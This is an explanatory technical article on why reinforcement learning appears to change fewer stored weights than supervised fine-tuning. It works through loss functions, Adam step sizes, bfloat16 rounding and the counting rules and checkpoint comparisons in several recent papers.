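# Sparsity of weight updates under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

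## Fine-tuning as a change to a model's weights

A language model is a mathematical function that uses adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, to turn an input text into a prediction. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, where the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus. They then adjust them in further training, called fine-tuning or post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a reward score, and training raises the probability of the answers that score well.

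*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training and found that RL had changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT had changed nearly all of them. But copying a tiny subset of SFT's changes into the original model can sometimes restore the skill SFT taught, so these percentages don't show that RL puts a new skill in a small part of the network while SFT spreads it everywhere. The reasons involve what training does to a single weight and how a computer stores the result.

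### Policies and weight updates

Let θ be the full list of a model's weights. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer y, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This output distribution is the model's policy, a term from RL. Changing θ generally changes these probabilities.

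Fine-tuning starts from weights θ₀ and ends at weights θ₁. The weight update is the difference θ₁ − θ₀, one number for each weight. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as the share of those numbers that equal zero:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of nonzero entries in θ₁ − θ₀) / (total number of weights)

If training leaves 6 billion of a model's 8 billion weights unchanged, the update sparsity is 75%. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a sparse update does not make the model sparse. The 6 billion unchanged weights keep their old values, which are mostly nonzero, and the model still uses them. The update is the difference between the weights before and after training, so a weight that changed during training and then returned to its original value counts as unchanged.

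### The two training losses

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. With E for an average over prompts and answers, they are:

SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ], where y comes from a fixed set of example answers

RL loss = −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], where y comes from the model itself

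In SFT, each example answer adds the negative log of its probability to the loss. If the model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36 and adds −log 0.36, or about 1.02. This amount falls only if the answer becomes more likely.

The RL loss has an extra factor, the advantage A, which measures how good an answer was compared with other answers to the same prompt. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a maths problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The negative sign reverses the direction of training, so the wrong answers become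 less likely. (If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt teaches nothing.)

So the losses differ in two ways. The answers come from somebody else in SFT but from the model itself in RL. SFT also only makes answers more likely, whereas RL usually makes bad answers less likely as well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes using GRPO to train a mathematical model, makes the same comparison through the gradient, the list of slopes that gives the direction in which each weight should move. For every method it considers, the gradient is an average of the slopes of log π(y | x), each multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token. In GRPO it is the advantage, plus a correction if the developers penalize drift from a reference model.

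### On-policy and off-policy data

Training data are on-policy if the current version of the model being trained generated them, and off-policy if they came from any other source, such as human writers, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Whether a method uses on-policy data is separate from whether it makes bad answers less likely, and the common methods include most combinations of the two.

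| Method | Source of the answers | On-policy? | Pushes bad answers down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | No | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The starting model, filtered for correctness | No | No |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The current model, filtered for correctness | Yes | No |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | A fixed set of answer pairs | No | Yes |
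| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and GRPO | The current model | Yes | Yes |

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many answers from a model, throw away the wrong ones, and run SFT on the rest. In the basic version, they sample once, before training begins. In the online version, they keep sampling from the model as it changes. Shenfeld and colleagues use an online version called "1–0 Reinforce", because it amounts to the RL loss with an advantage of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The two versions start out almost the same, since the current model at the first step is the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* compared them on a model with 1.3 billion weights and found that they performed similarly early in training, but the online version performed better later.

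DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse, most strongly when the model, measured against a reference copy, still ranks them in the wrong order. The pairs normally come from a fixed dataset, which is why Mukherjee and colleagues label DPO off-policy, but the loss does not require one. *LaViDa-R1* (2026), a paper on a multimodal diffusion language model, describes an online DPO that builds its pairs from the model's own fresh samples.

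Even PPO and GRPO are only approximately on-policy in practice. In most of their runs for *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made four updates on each batch of sampled answers, so by the fourth update the answers came from a slightly older policy. They show that the resulting error in the loss shrinks with the square of the step, so it is small for small steps. Distributed systems add a further delay because the machines that generate answers may have an out-of-date copy of the weights.

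The labels "SFT" and "RL" therefore do not correspond exactly to off-policy and on-policy training. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as RL although its data are off-policy, and they count rejection sampling as SFT although the answers come from the model itself or a recent version of it. A finding about "RL" that rests partly on DPO models covers both on-policy and off-policy training.

### KL divergence

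Counting changed weights is one way to measure how far training has moved a model. Another is to ignore the weights and compare the outputs. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between two probability distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all answers y of p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order. For example, if there are only two possible answers, and p gives each a probability of 0.5 while q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then KL(p ‖ q) is about 0.51 and KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.37. The order matters because the comparison is weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. The divergence is large when training has removed probability from answers the original model often gave, if the original model comes first, or when training has made rare answers common, if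 the trained model comes first.

Authors use different names for the two orders of the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" when the original model comes first, while Zhu and colleagues use it when the trained model comes first, so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

Many RL set-ups subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near a reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues leave out this penalty in their runs, as do Zhu and colleagues in most of theirs. The KL divergence compares the models' outputs, so two models can differ in many weights and still have a KL divergence of zero, because different settings of the weights can compute the same function.

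### How large a step an optimizer takes

The gradient gives a direction for each weight, and an optimizer turns it into a step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, multiplies the gradient g by a small constant, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weight, so the size of the step is proportional to the size of the gradient.

Adam, the optimizer in almost universal use for language models, behaves differently. It keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for the gradient squared, and takes a step of

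η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the gradient on some weight is steadily 0.001. Then m is 0.001, √v is 0.001 as well, and the ratio is 1, so the weight moves by η. If the gradient is steadily 10 instead, m and √v both grow ten-thousandfold, the ratio is still 1, and the weight still moves by η. With a learning rate of 0.000003, typical for RL, SGD would move the weight by 0.000000003 in the first case and 0.00003 in the second. Adam moves it by 0.000003 in both.

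The step is only roughly η, and Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) work through the exceptions in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. When the gradient keeps changing sign, m cancels out while v does not, and the step shrinks towards zero. When a large gradient follows a long quiet spell, m grows faster than v, and the step can exceed η for a while. They prove that the step can never exceed 10η with Adam's default settings, and even a gradient sequence they built to provoke the effect reached only 6.57η. They did not measure the ratio of the step to η in real training runs, so "roughly η" rests on the formula and on indirect evidence. Still, it implies that step size under Adam depends far more on the learning rate than on the strength of the training signal, so a weak signal does not by itself mean small steps.

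### What bfloat16 storage hides

Most language models today compute with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that cannot store every number exactly. It has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two. Near 0.02, an ordinary size for a weight in a language model, the gap is about 0.000122. A stored weight of that size changes only if the step is larger than about half the gap, or 0.000061. An Adam step of 0.000003 is about a twentieth of that threshold, so it leaves the stored weight unchanged.

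Whether the small step changes the weight depends on how the developers set up the training. If they keep everything in bfloat16, the optimizer adds 0.000003 and the result rounds back to the old value. The next step starts from that same value, so a thousand such steps in a row would leave the weight unchanged.

The standard arrangement avoids this by keeping master weights, a second copy of every weight in a 32-bit format with a far finer grid. The optimizer adds its steps to the master copy, where they accumulate, and the software rounds that copy to bfloat16 for each pass through the network. After twenty steps in the same direction, the master weight has moved by 0.00006 but the bfloat16 weight has not changed. The twenty-first step takes the master weight past the halfway point to the next bfloat16 value, and the bfloat16 weight jumps by the full 0.000122. Until then, the steps have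 no effect on the model's answers, because the network computes with the rounded values. Miahi and Belilovsky call an update "compute-visible" if it changes the value that the next pass will use.

All the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared were in bfloat16, which complicates the meaning of an unchanged weight. If a weight has the same value in two bfloat16 files, it may never have received a nonzero gradient, or it may have moved away and come back. It may also have received many small updates that rounding erased, or its higher-precision master copy may have changed too little to round to a different bfloat16 value. The files alone don't show which of these happened.

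### A model with four weights

A changed weight is also ambiguous, as a toy example can show. A model adds up its four weights and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. It answers "no" before training and "yes" afterward.

| Weight | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| b | −0.30 | −0.29 | +0.01 |
| c | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| d | −0.80 | 0.80 | +1.60 |
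| Total | −0.40 | 1.21 | +1.61 |

All four weights changed, each by more than the local bfloat16 gap, so update sparsity is zero. Copying only the new value of d into the original model, an operation researchers call grafting, brings the total to 1.20, and the model answers "yes". Copying in the new values of a, b and c instead gives −0.39, and the model still answers "no". The change to d is therefore sufficient for the new behaviour and, in this example, also necessary.

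A different training run might have produced the same answer by raising a and b by 0.25 each and leaving c and d unchanged. The total would be 0.10, again a "yes". This update is sparser, with half the weights unchanged, but either change alone would leave the total at −0.15. Reproducing this run's behaviour therefore requires both changes, which is more than the other run requires.

A weight update can be described by how many weights changed, which ones changed, and which changes are enough to produce the behaviour. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Four weights changed in the first run and two in the second, but even two runs with equal counts could have changed entirely different weights. A count also cannot show which changes are enough to produce the behaviour, because the +0.01 change to a and the +1.60 change to d each add one to it.

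Whether a set of weights is "enough" also depends on whether the test is copying or retraining, because weights that can learn a skill when trained alone are not necessarily the ones that produce it after ordinary training. In the first run, the change to a had almost no effect. But if the developers froze b, c and d at their original values and trained only a, they could still get a "yes" by raising it above 0.90. Similarly, in real models, *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that RL on a randomly chosen 0.05% to 1% of the weights roughly matched RL on all of them.

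## How many weights each method changes

Researchers measure update sparsity by comparing a model's weights before and after training and counting the ones that stayed the same. The two main measurements use different rules for when two stored numbers count as equal, and for some models the choice of rule changes the result by more than 20 percentage points.

### When a weight counts as unchanged

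Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues scale the tolerance to the size of the weight. With w₀ for the value before training and w₁ for the value after, the rules are:

Absolute rule: unchanged if |w₁ − w₀| ≤ 0.00001

Relative rule: unchanged if |w₁ − w₀| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w₀|, |w₁|)

The relative rule allows a difference of 0.1%, but bfloat16 has only seven fraction bits, so two different bfloat16 values always differ by at least 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.39%. Two values therefore pass the test only if every bit is the same.

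The absolute rule can miss real changes to weights smaller than about 0.002. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart. If training moves a weight of 0.001 to the next value, the weight changes by about 0.76%, but the rule counts it as unchanged because the difference is below 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues give the extreme case of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which the rule also counts as unchanged, although more than a hundred bfloat16 values lie in between. The two rules always agree for weights larger than about 0.002, because even the smallest possible change exceeds the tolerance. For a weight of 0.02, that change is 0.000122, about twelve times the tolerance.

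They also argue that the absolute rule can understate update sparsity by counting a weight as changed when its bfloat16 value is the same. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 0.00001, but both round to 1024 in bfloat16, where the gap between values at that size is 8. This error occurs only when the numbers are compared before rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues compared files already in bfloat16, where both numbers would be stored as 1024, so for their data the absolute rule can overstate update sparsity but not understate it.

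### What the public checkpoints show

Mukherjee and colleagues downloaded checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. They compared the weights before and after each stage of training. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in three models: the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Tulu 3, and Eurus-2-7B-SFT.

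One of the RL models was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL from a pretrained model without any SFT. After more than 8,000 training steps, 86.0% of its weights were unchanged, which shows that RL updates can be sparse even without earlier SFT.

The paper's main table has ten RL models, and six of them come from preference methods, which learn from answers labelled better or worse. DPO is one of these, and KTO, ORPO and SimPO are others. All six trained on fixed data. The four on-policy models range from 68.5% to 86.0%, so both figures above 90% come from preference methods. (The paper also reports DPO models with only about 7% of weights unchanged, trained on answers unlike their own, so even preference methods do not always give sparse updates.)

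An appendix to the paper repeats the count with finer tolerances. The finest, 0.00000001, misses changes only in weights smaller than about 0.000002, so it is close to a bit-by-bit comparison.

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7b-kto | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
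| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| mistral-orpo-beta | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The effect of the tolerance varies widely between models. In deepseek-math-7b-rl, nearly every weight that changed did so by more than 0.00001, so a finer tolerance hardly affects the count. In the PPO model, 28% of all weights changed by less than that. In Eurus-7b-kto, the sparsest model in the table, a finer tolerance raises the share of weights counted as changed from 4.0% to 28.2%. The paper reports that RL changes as little as 5% of a model in some cases, but under the finest tolerance, every model in the appendix had at least 12% of its weights changed.

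The appendix also includes a model that the main table leaves out, mistral-orpo-alpha, with 53.2% of its weights unchanged under the absolute rule and 50.4% under the finest tolerance. And it corrects what looks like a labelling slip. The main table gives 86.5% for a SimPO model based on Llama-3-Instruct, but in the appendix that figure belongs to a different SimPO model and the Llama-3-Instruct one has 76.4%. Across the twelve models in the appendix, the finest tolerance gives a range of 50% to 88%. (DeepSeek-R1-Zero is not among the twelve, so its 86.0% has no finer count to set beside it.)

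Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on mostly newer models with their relative rule. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. All their RL models learned from verifiable rewards, such as whether a final answer is correct, so preference methods play no part in these figures. Some rows of their table share a starting model or a developer, which makes the comparison fairer:

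| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 79.9% |

The UniReason models give the closest comparison. Both were trained on mathematics from the same pretrained model, but SFT changed 81% of the weights and RL changed 32%. In the Klear pipeline, SFT changed almost every weight, and RL then changed about three in ten. When other developers applied RL to the pretrained model that Klear started from, it changed two in ten. SFT therefore changed more weights than RL even when the starting model was the same and the count was exact.

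### Why the later figures for RL are lower

Zhu and colleagues note that their RL figures are lower than the earlier ones, and take this as a reason to count bit by bit and to look again at current models. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about merging models trained by RL, applied an absolute threshold of 0.00001 to some of the same models. It reports 77.4% of weights unchanged for DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, against 53.8% in the exact count, and 70.3% for DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, against 45.5%. Because the models are the same, the counting rule alone accounts for the difference of about 24 percentage points. Both models start from the SFT model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for which both counts give 2.8% of weights unchanged. The threshold therefore widens the measured gap between SFT and RL, at least in this family, because it counts many small RL changes as no change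 but does so for almost no SFT changes.

The rest of the difference comes from the choice of models. Five of Zhu and colleagues' RL models have less than 60% of their weights unchanged, and all five started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In their other RL models, 62% to 92% of the weights are unchanged, close to the 50% to 88% that Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix gives with the finest tolerance. The two lowest, at 38% and 36%, are versions of ProRL, which Nvidia trained for unusually long, over 3,000 steps, on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. RL changed more than 60% of the weights in these two models, so "a small subnetwork" is not a good description of what it changed.

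Wu and colleagues also found models that don't fit the pattern. MiniMath, an SFT model, kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG, an RL model, kept only 46.5%. Another SFT model, Satori-SFT-7B, kept 21.8% unchanged, above the top of both earlier SFT ranges. MiniMath and the GPG model can't be compared directly because they have different starting points. But they show that the SFT and RL ranges overlap, so the share of weights that changed isn't enough to tell which method a developer used.

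### One step, several steps and a whole run

All of these figures compare the weights at the start of a training run with those at the end. Other papers report much higher figures, but they count the changes made by a single optimizer step, so the two kinds of figures aren't comparable.

The number of weights that change in a single step matters in practice because large RL systems update the weights on some machines and generate answers on others, so the updated weights have to be sent between them. Miahi and Belilovsky wanted to send only the weights whose bfloat16 values had changed. They ran GRPO for 400 steps on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and compared the weights bit by bit before and after each step. On average, a step left about 99% of the weights unchanged, and every step left more than 98% unchanged. Sending only the changed weights cut the data for a model with 7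 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 30 billion weights, in which about 0.6% of the bfloat16 values changed between one synchronization and the next.

A run can change most of the weights even if each step leaves 99% of them unchanged. If each step changed a random 1% of the weights and none returned to its original value, only about 2% would be unchanged after 400 steps, and the update would look as dense as one from SFT. Real RL runs leave far more weights unchanged, so later steps must mostly change weights that earlier steps had already changed, or undo earlier changes.

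When Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights up to eight steps apart, more than 98% were unchanged. If a random 1% of weights had changed at each step, about 92% would have been unchanged after eight steps. One likely reason for the difference is that a master weight close to the halfway point between two bfloat16 values can round up after one step and down after the next, so the same weight keeps switching back and forth between them.

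Mukherjee and colleagues followed a longer stretch of training, using 21 checkpoints from one run of PRIME, an on-policy RL method that rewards the steps of an answer as well as its result. About 7% of the weights changed between neighbouring checkpoints on average, while update sparsity fell slowly and levelled off at about 80%. If a fresh random 7% had changed each time, less than a quarter of the weights would have stayed unchanged to the end. By the end of the run, about 20% of the weights had new values, about 8% had changed but returned to their original values, and about 72% had not changed at any saved checkpoint. The last group would include any weight that changed and returned to its original value between two saves.

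Mukherjee and colleagues think that further training has less and less effect on update sparsity. Their evidence is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME and still left 86.0% of its weights unchanged. But the two models also differ in size, data and algorithm, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of longer training. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that all the models could be undertrained, though they consider it unlikely.

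Other runs give less reason to expect sparsity to stop falling near 80%. Wu and colleagues tracked PPO training in two models, with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, and found that update sparsity kept falling gradually while accuracy went up and down. In one of Zhu and colleagues' own runs, the share of changed weights was still growing between steps 240 and 1,200. The ProRL models, trained for over 3,000 steps, left a much smaller share of their weights unchanged than shorter runs from the same starting model, which left 46% to 54% unchanged. ProRL also used more varied data, so the extra steps may not be the whole reason. The plateau at 80% comes from one run, and sparsity can also level off simply because the learning rate has fallen close to zero.

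### What the checkpoints leave uncontrolled

The developers of the public checkpoints chose training settings for their own purposes, so the SFT and RL models in these tables differ in learning rate, number of steps, data, starting model and the number format used during training. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this. They varied some factors one at a time in their own runs, but used public checkpoints where a controlled experiment would have cost too much.

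The learning rate may be the most serious of these differences, since under Adam it largely sets the size of every step. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, list the rates used to train some of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. The SFT models used 0.000002, 0.000005 and 0.00002, while the PPO model used 0.000001 and PRIME used 0.0000005. The highest SFT rate is 40 times PRIME's. RL tends to become unstable when the policy changes quickly, and in Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, learning rates above about 0.000005 destabilized training. Developers therefore usually choose lower rates for RL than for SFT, so a comparison of typical models will mix the effect of the method with that of its usual learning rate.

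The number of training steps matters because small movements can add up. If all the steps go in the same direction, a weight can move about as far in 4,000 steps at a low learning rate as in 100 steps at a rate 40 times higher. Published models often come without full training details, so readers can't always work out how far the weights could have moved.

SFT and RL runs usually differ in both their data and their starting models. In the standard pipeline, SFT begins with a pretrained model that has never learned to answer in the required style, and RL begins with the model that SFT produced. SFT may change more weights partly because the model has more left to learn. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the RL runs on Qwen3 base models weaken this explanation, since they also began from pretrained models and still left most weights unchanged. The UniReason pair weakens it further, although its two models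 may not have learned from the same answers even though both trained on mathematics. In SFT the answers come from outside the model being trained, and whether this affects how many weights change is a separate question about causes.

The number format used in training is easy to overlook because nearly all the published files are in bfloat16, whether or not the developer kept 32-bit master weights. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training without master weights needs a higher learning rate to make up for the steps lost to rounding. Without them, rounding therefore lowers the count of changed weights by discarding small steps, while the higher learning rate raises it by making the steps larger.

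Measured sparsity also depends on the number format used to count changes, so a sparsity figure is incomplete without the format. In the RL runs described by *SparseRL-Sync*, the updates were very sparse in bfloat16, even sparser in an 8-bit format, and much denser in the 32-bit weights.

### A comparison with the training settings matched

A direct test would train copies of one model, some with SFT and others with RL, using the same learning rate, number of steps, prompts and number format. Piskorz and colleagues ran a narrower experiment that controls for most of these. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher writes the answers in the off-policy version, while in the on-policy version the student writes them and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token. Everything else can stay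 the same, including the loss.

Their main student was a Llama model with 1 billion weights. They trained it for 150 steps with 32 prompts per step, on medical questions, science questions and arithmetic puzzles, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They say they measure update sparsity as Mukherjee and colleagues did, but they use a tolerance of 0.000001, a tenth of the one in that earlier work.

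| Learning rate | Unchanged weights, across all versions |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 85.3% to 89.6% |
| 0.00005 | 51.9% to 60.0% |

Raising the learning rate fivefold reduced update sparsity by about 30 percentage points. Switching between off-policy training and on-policy training, where the student generates the answers, made much less difference. Off-policy updates were at least as sparse as on-policy updates in every matched comparison. The direction of the KL divergence had a small effect. In on-policy training, updates were generally sparser when the student's distribution came first in the formula.

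In a finer sweep on the arithmetic task, with six learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00006, update sparsity fell almost linearly as the learning rate rose, for both sources of answers. The result also held with a tolerance of 0.00000001, without gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each gradient), and on mathematics problems with answers about five times as long, though the mathematics test had only one run per setting.

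Given these numbers, the differences in the checkpoint tables are hard to attribute to the training method alone. Students that imitated a teacher's own answers, at a learning rate within the range used for the SFT models above, left more than 85% of their weights unchanged, so their updates were as sparse as those of most of the RL models. However, these runs were short, and the full SFT stages behind public models may involve many more steps.

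Learning rate doesn't predict sparsity across set-ups either. PRIME's learning rate was a twentieth of the lower distillation rate, and it trained for fewer than 400 steps, yet more of its weights changed. The tolerances can't explain this, because the distillation study used the finer one, which should have resulted in more weights being counted as changed. One possible reason is the number format used during training, since the same small updates can accumulate in one format and disappear in another.

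Distillation also leaves out some of what separates RL from SFT. The teacher's probabilities give the student detailed guidance at every token, while a typical RL reward is a single score for the whole answer. Distillation also gives no answer a negative advantage. Both learning rates in the main comparison are higher than those at which GRPO became unstable for Miahi and Belilovsky, and the students had at most 1.5 billion weights. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy data need not make updates sparser when the loss and learning rate are the same, but it can't show whether RL's reward and advantage would make them sparser.

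## Why reinforcement learning leaves more stored weights unchanged

RL may leave more stored weights unchanged than SFT because it usually takes smaller steps, and rounding to bfloat16 erases small steps. A model trained on its own answers may also need to change less than one trained to imitate answers from another source, and RL algorithms may limit how far each step can move the policy. The evidence for rounding is the most direct, but rounding alone doesn't explain why so many weights are still unchanged after hundreds or thousands of steps.

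### Rounding in a single step

At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 needs about 20 Adam steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. Near 0.0005, bfloat16 values are only 0.0000038 apart, so a single step is enough to change a weight of that size.

Some developers run SFT at a learning rate of 0.00002, nearly seven times higher. The larger weight then changes at the fourth step, while the smaller one still changes at the first step, by about five bfloat16 values.

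| Weight | Gap between bfloat16 values | Steps needed at 0.000003 | Steps needed at 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0000038 | 1 | 1 |

These counts assume that the optimizer keeps 32-bit master weights. Without them, the weight of 0.02 would never change at either learning rate, because even a step of 0.00002 is less than half the gap.

Miahi and Belilovsky give a general rule that a step is unlikely to change a weight more than about 256 times its size, because half the gap between neighboring stored values is always between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size. For a step equal to the learning rate of 0.000003, the cutoff is a weight of about 0.00077. In their five models, the median weight size was between 0.010 and 0.018, and 95% to 98% of the weights were above the cutoff. Rounding would therefore hide the change in about that share of the weights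 if every step were exactly as large as the learning rate.

The measured share was even higher, about 99%, though an appendix to the paper gives about 97% in one place. Miahi and Belilovsky suggest two reasons. The gradient on a weight often changes sign from one batch to the next, which makes Adam's steps smaller than the learning rate, and many master weights are near the middle of their rounding interval, so they must move farther before the stored values change.

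A rough calculation suggests that small updates and bfloat16 rounding can explain why so few stored weights change at each step. In a separate run with 32-bit master weights, more than 99.4% of a model's bfloat16 weights stayed the same at each step. The median weight was 0.0177, and bfloat16 values near it are 0.000122 apart. If a weight of that size moved by the full learning rate of 0.000003 at every step, it would cross a rounding boundary about once in 41 steps, so about 2.5% of such weights would change at any given step. That is several times the overall share that changed, which was under 0.6%. But when the gradient is pure noise, Adam's usual settings give a typical step of less than a quarter of the learning rate, because positive and negative gradients largely cancel in the running average. Steps of that size would lower the estimate from 2.5% to about 0.5%.

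Rounding in a single step can't explain the whole difference between RL and SFT. At SFT's learning rate of 0.00002, the cutoff rises to about 0.005, which is still below the median weight in all five models, so a single SFT step would also leave most weights unchanged. The two methods differ more in how quickly their steps add up. Changing a weight of 0.02 takes four steps with SFT and 21 with RL.

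### Whether the unchanged weights receive any training signal

Mukherjee and colleagues give a different explanation. In their PRIME run, 72% of weights had the same value in every saved checkpoint, and they describe these weights as untouched throughout training. This would mean that most of the network receives no signal from RL.

Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients during GRPO training and found that fewer than 1% were exactly zero at each step, so nearly every weight received a nonzero gradient. This held in every model they tried, and when they changed the learning rate.

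A nonzero gradient could still be too small to change a weight. Adam divides by √v + ε, so when a gradient is far below ε, which is usually 10⁻⁸, the step shrinks with the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky consider this rare in RL. One way to test for it is to check whether the master weights moved.

*SparseRL-Sync* took a model with 30 billion weights, compared its weights before and after each synchronization in a GRPO run, and counted the changes in four number formats.

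| Format | Fraction bits | Weights that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 3 in the common version | 0.07% |

Every row shows the same run, so the differences come only from the format. Almost every master weight changed, but rarely by enough to change its bfloat16 value. The result was nearly identical in four other RL set-ups, including one in which the model acted as an agent. In these set-ups, 99.4% to 99.7% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 weights did.

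FP16, another 16-bit format, has three more fraction bits than bfloat16, so the gaps between the values it can represent are one-eighth as wide. Four times as many stored weights changed in FP16 as in bfloat16. The increase was probably less than eightfold partly because the smallest weights already change in bfloat16, so narrower gaps add no further changes for them.

For a weight near 0.02, 32-bit storage can record a change as small as 0.000000001, about one three-thousandth of a typical RL step. So the 32-bit count shows that nearly all the weights received an update in these runs, but not that they all changed by a meaningful amount.

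Neither group measured PRIME, so its gradients might have been different, but its unchanged weights don't require a special explanation. The public PRIME model used a learning rate of 0.0000005. If the gradient on a weight were pure noise, 1,000 steps of that size would typically leave the weight only about 0.000016 from where it started. A weight of 0.02 has to move almost four times that far before its bfloat16 value changes. Most of PRIME's weights could therefore have moved at every step and still appear unchanged in the saved files.

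### Raising the precision or the learning rate

If rounding hides the updates, the sparsity should disappear when developers train with a finer number format or larger steps, and researchers have tried both.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran RL entirely in 32-bit precision, and the sparsity disappeared. This test goes further than counting the changed weights from one run in several formats, because the network also computed with the higher-precision weights. Performance on the task stayed the same with nearly all weights free to change, so the exact zeros in the update seem to be a by-product of the number format rather than something RL needs.

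Zhu and colleagues kept bfloat16 and raised the learning rate so that more updates would be large enough to change the stored weights. They report that the sparsity largely disappeared. They take this as evidence against zero gradients as the cause, since a zero gradient multiplied by a larger learning rate is still zero. The paper doesn't give the learning rates or the resulting sparsity, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

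Miahi and Belilovsky also tried different learning rates in their GRPO runs, and again more weights changed at higher rates. The same pattern appeared during warmup, the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. They raised it from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 steps. Nearly all the weights were unchanged at the first step, when the rate was close to zero. The share of unchanged weights fell to about 98% by step 20, when the rate reached its full value.

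Sparsity then climbed back to between 99% and 99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps, although the learning rate stayed constant. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's two running averages. Early in training, the average of the gradient responds faster than the average of its square, which makes the steps temporarily larger. The dip therefore reflects both the learning rate and the recent history of the gradients, which together determine the step size that matters for rounding.

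The low learning rates that keep RL stable also make most weight updates too small to show up after rounding to bfloat16. If this were the whole explanation, SFT with the same learning rate and number of steps would leave about as many weights unchanged.

### How small steps cancel over a whole run

Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the unchanged weights to rounding alone. Their RL software, verl, keeps the optimizer's numbers in 32-bit precision, so rounding does not erase small steps. If most weights are still unchanged after a thousand updates, something must have stopped their steps from adding up.

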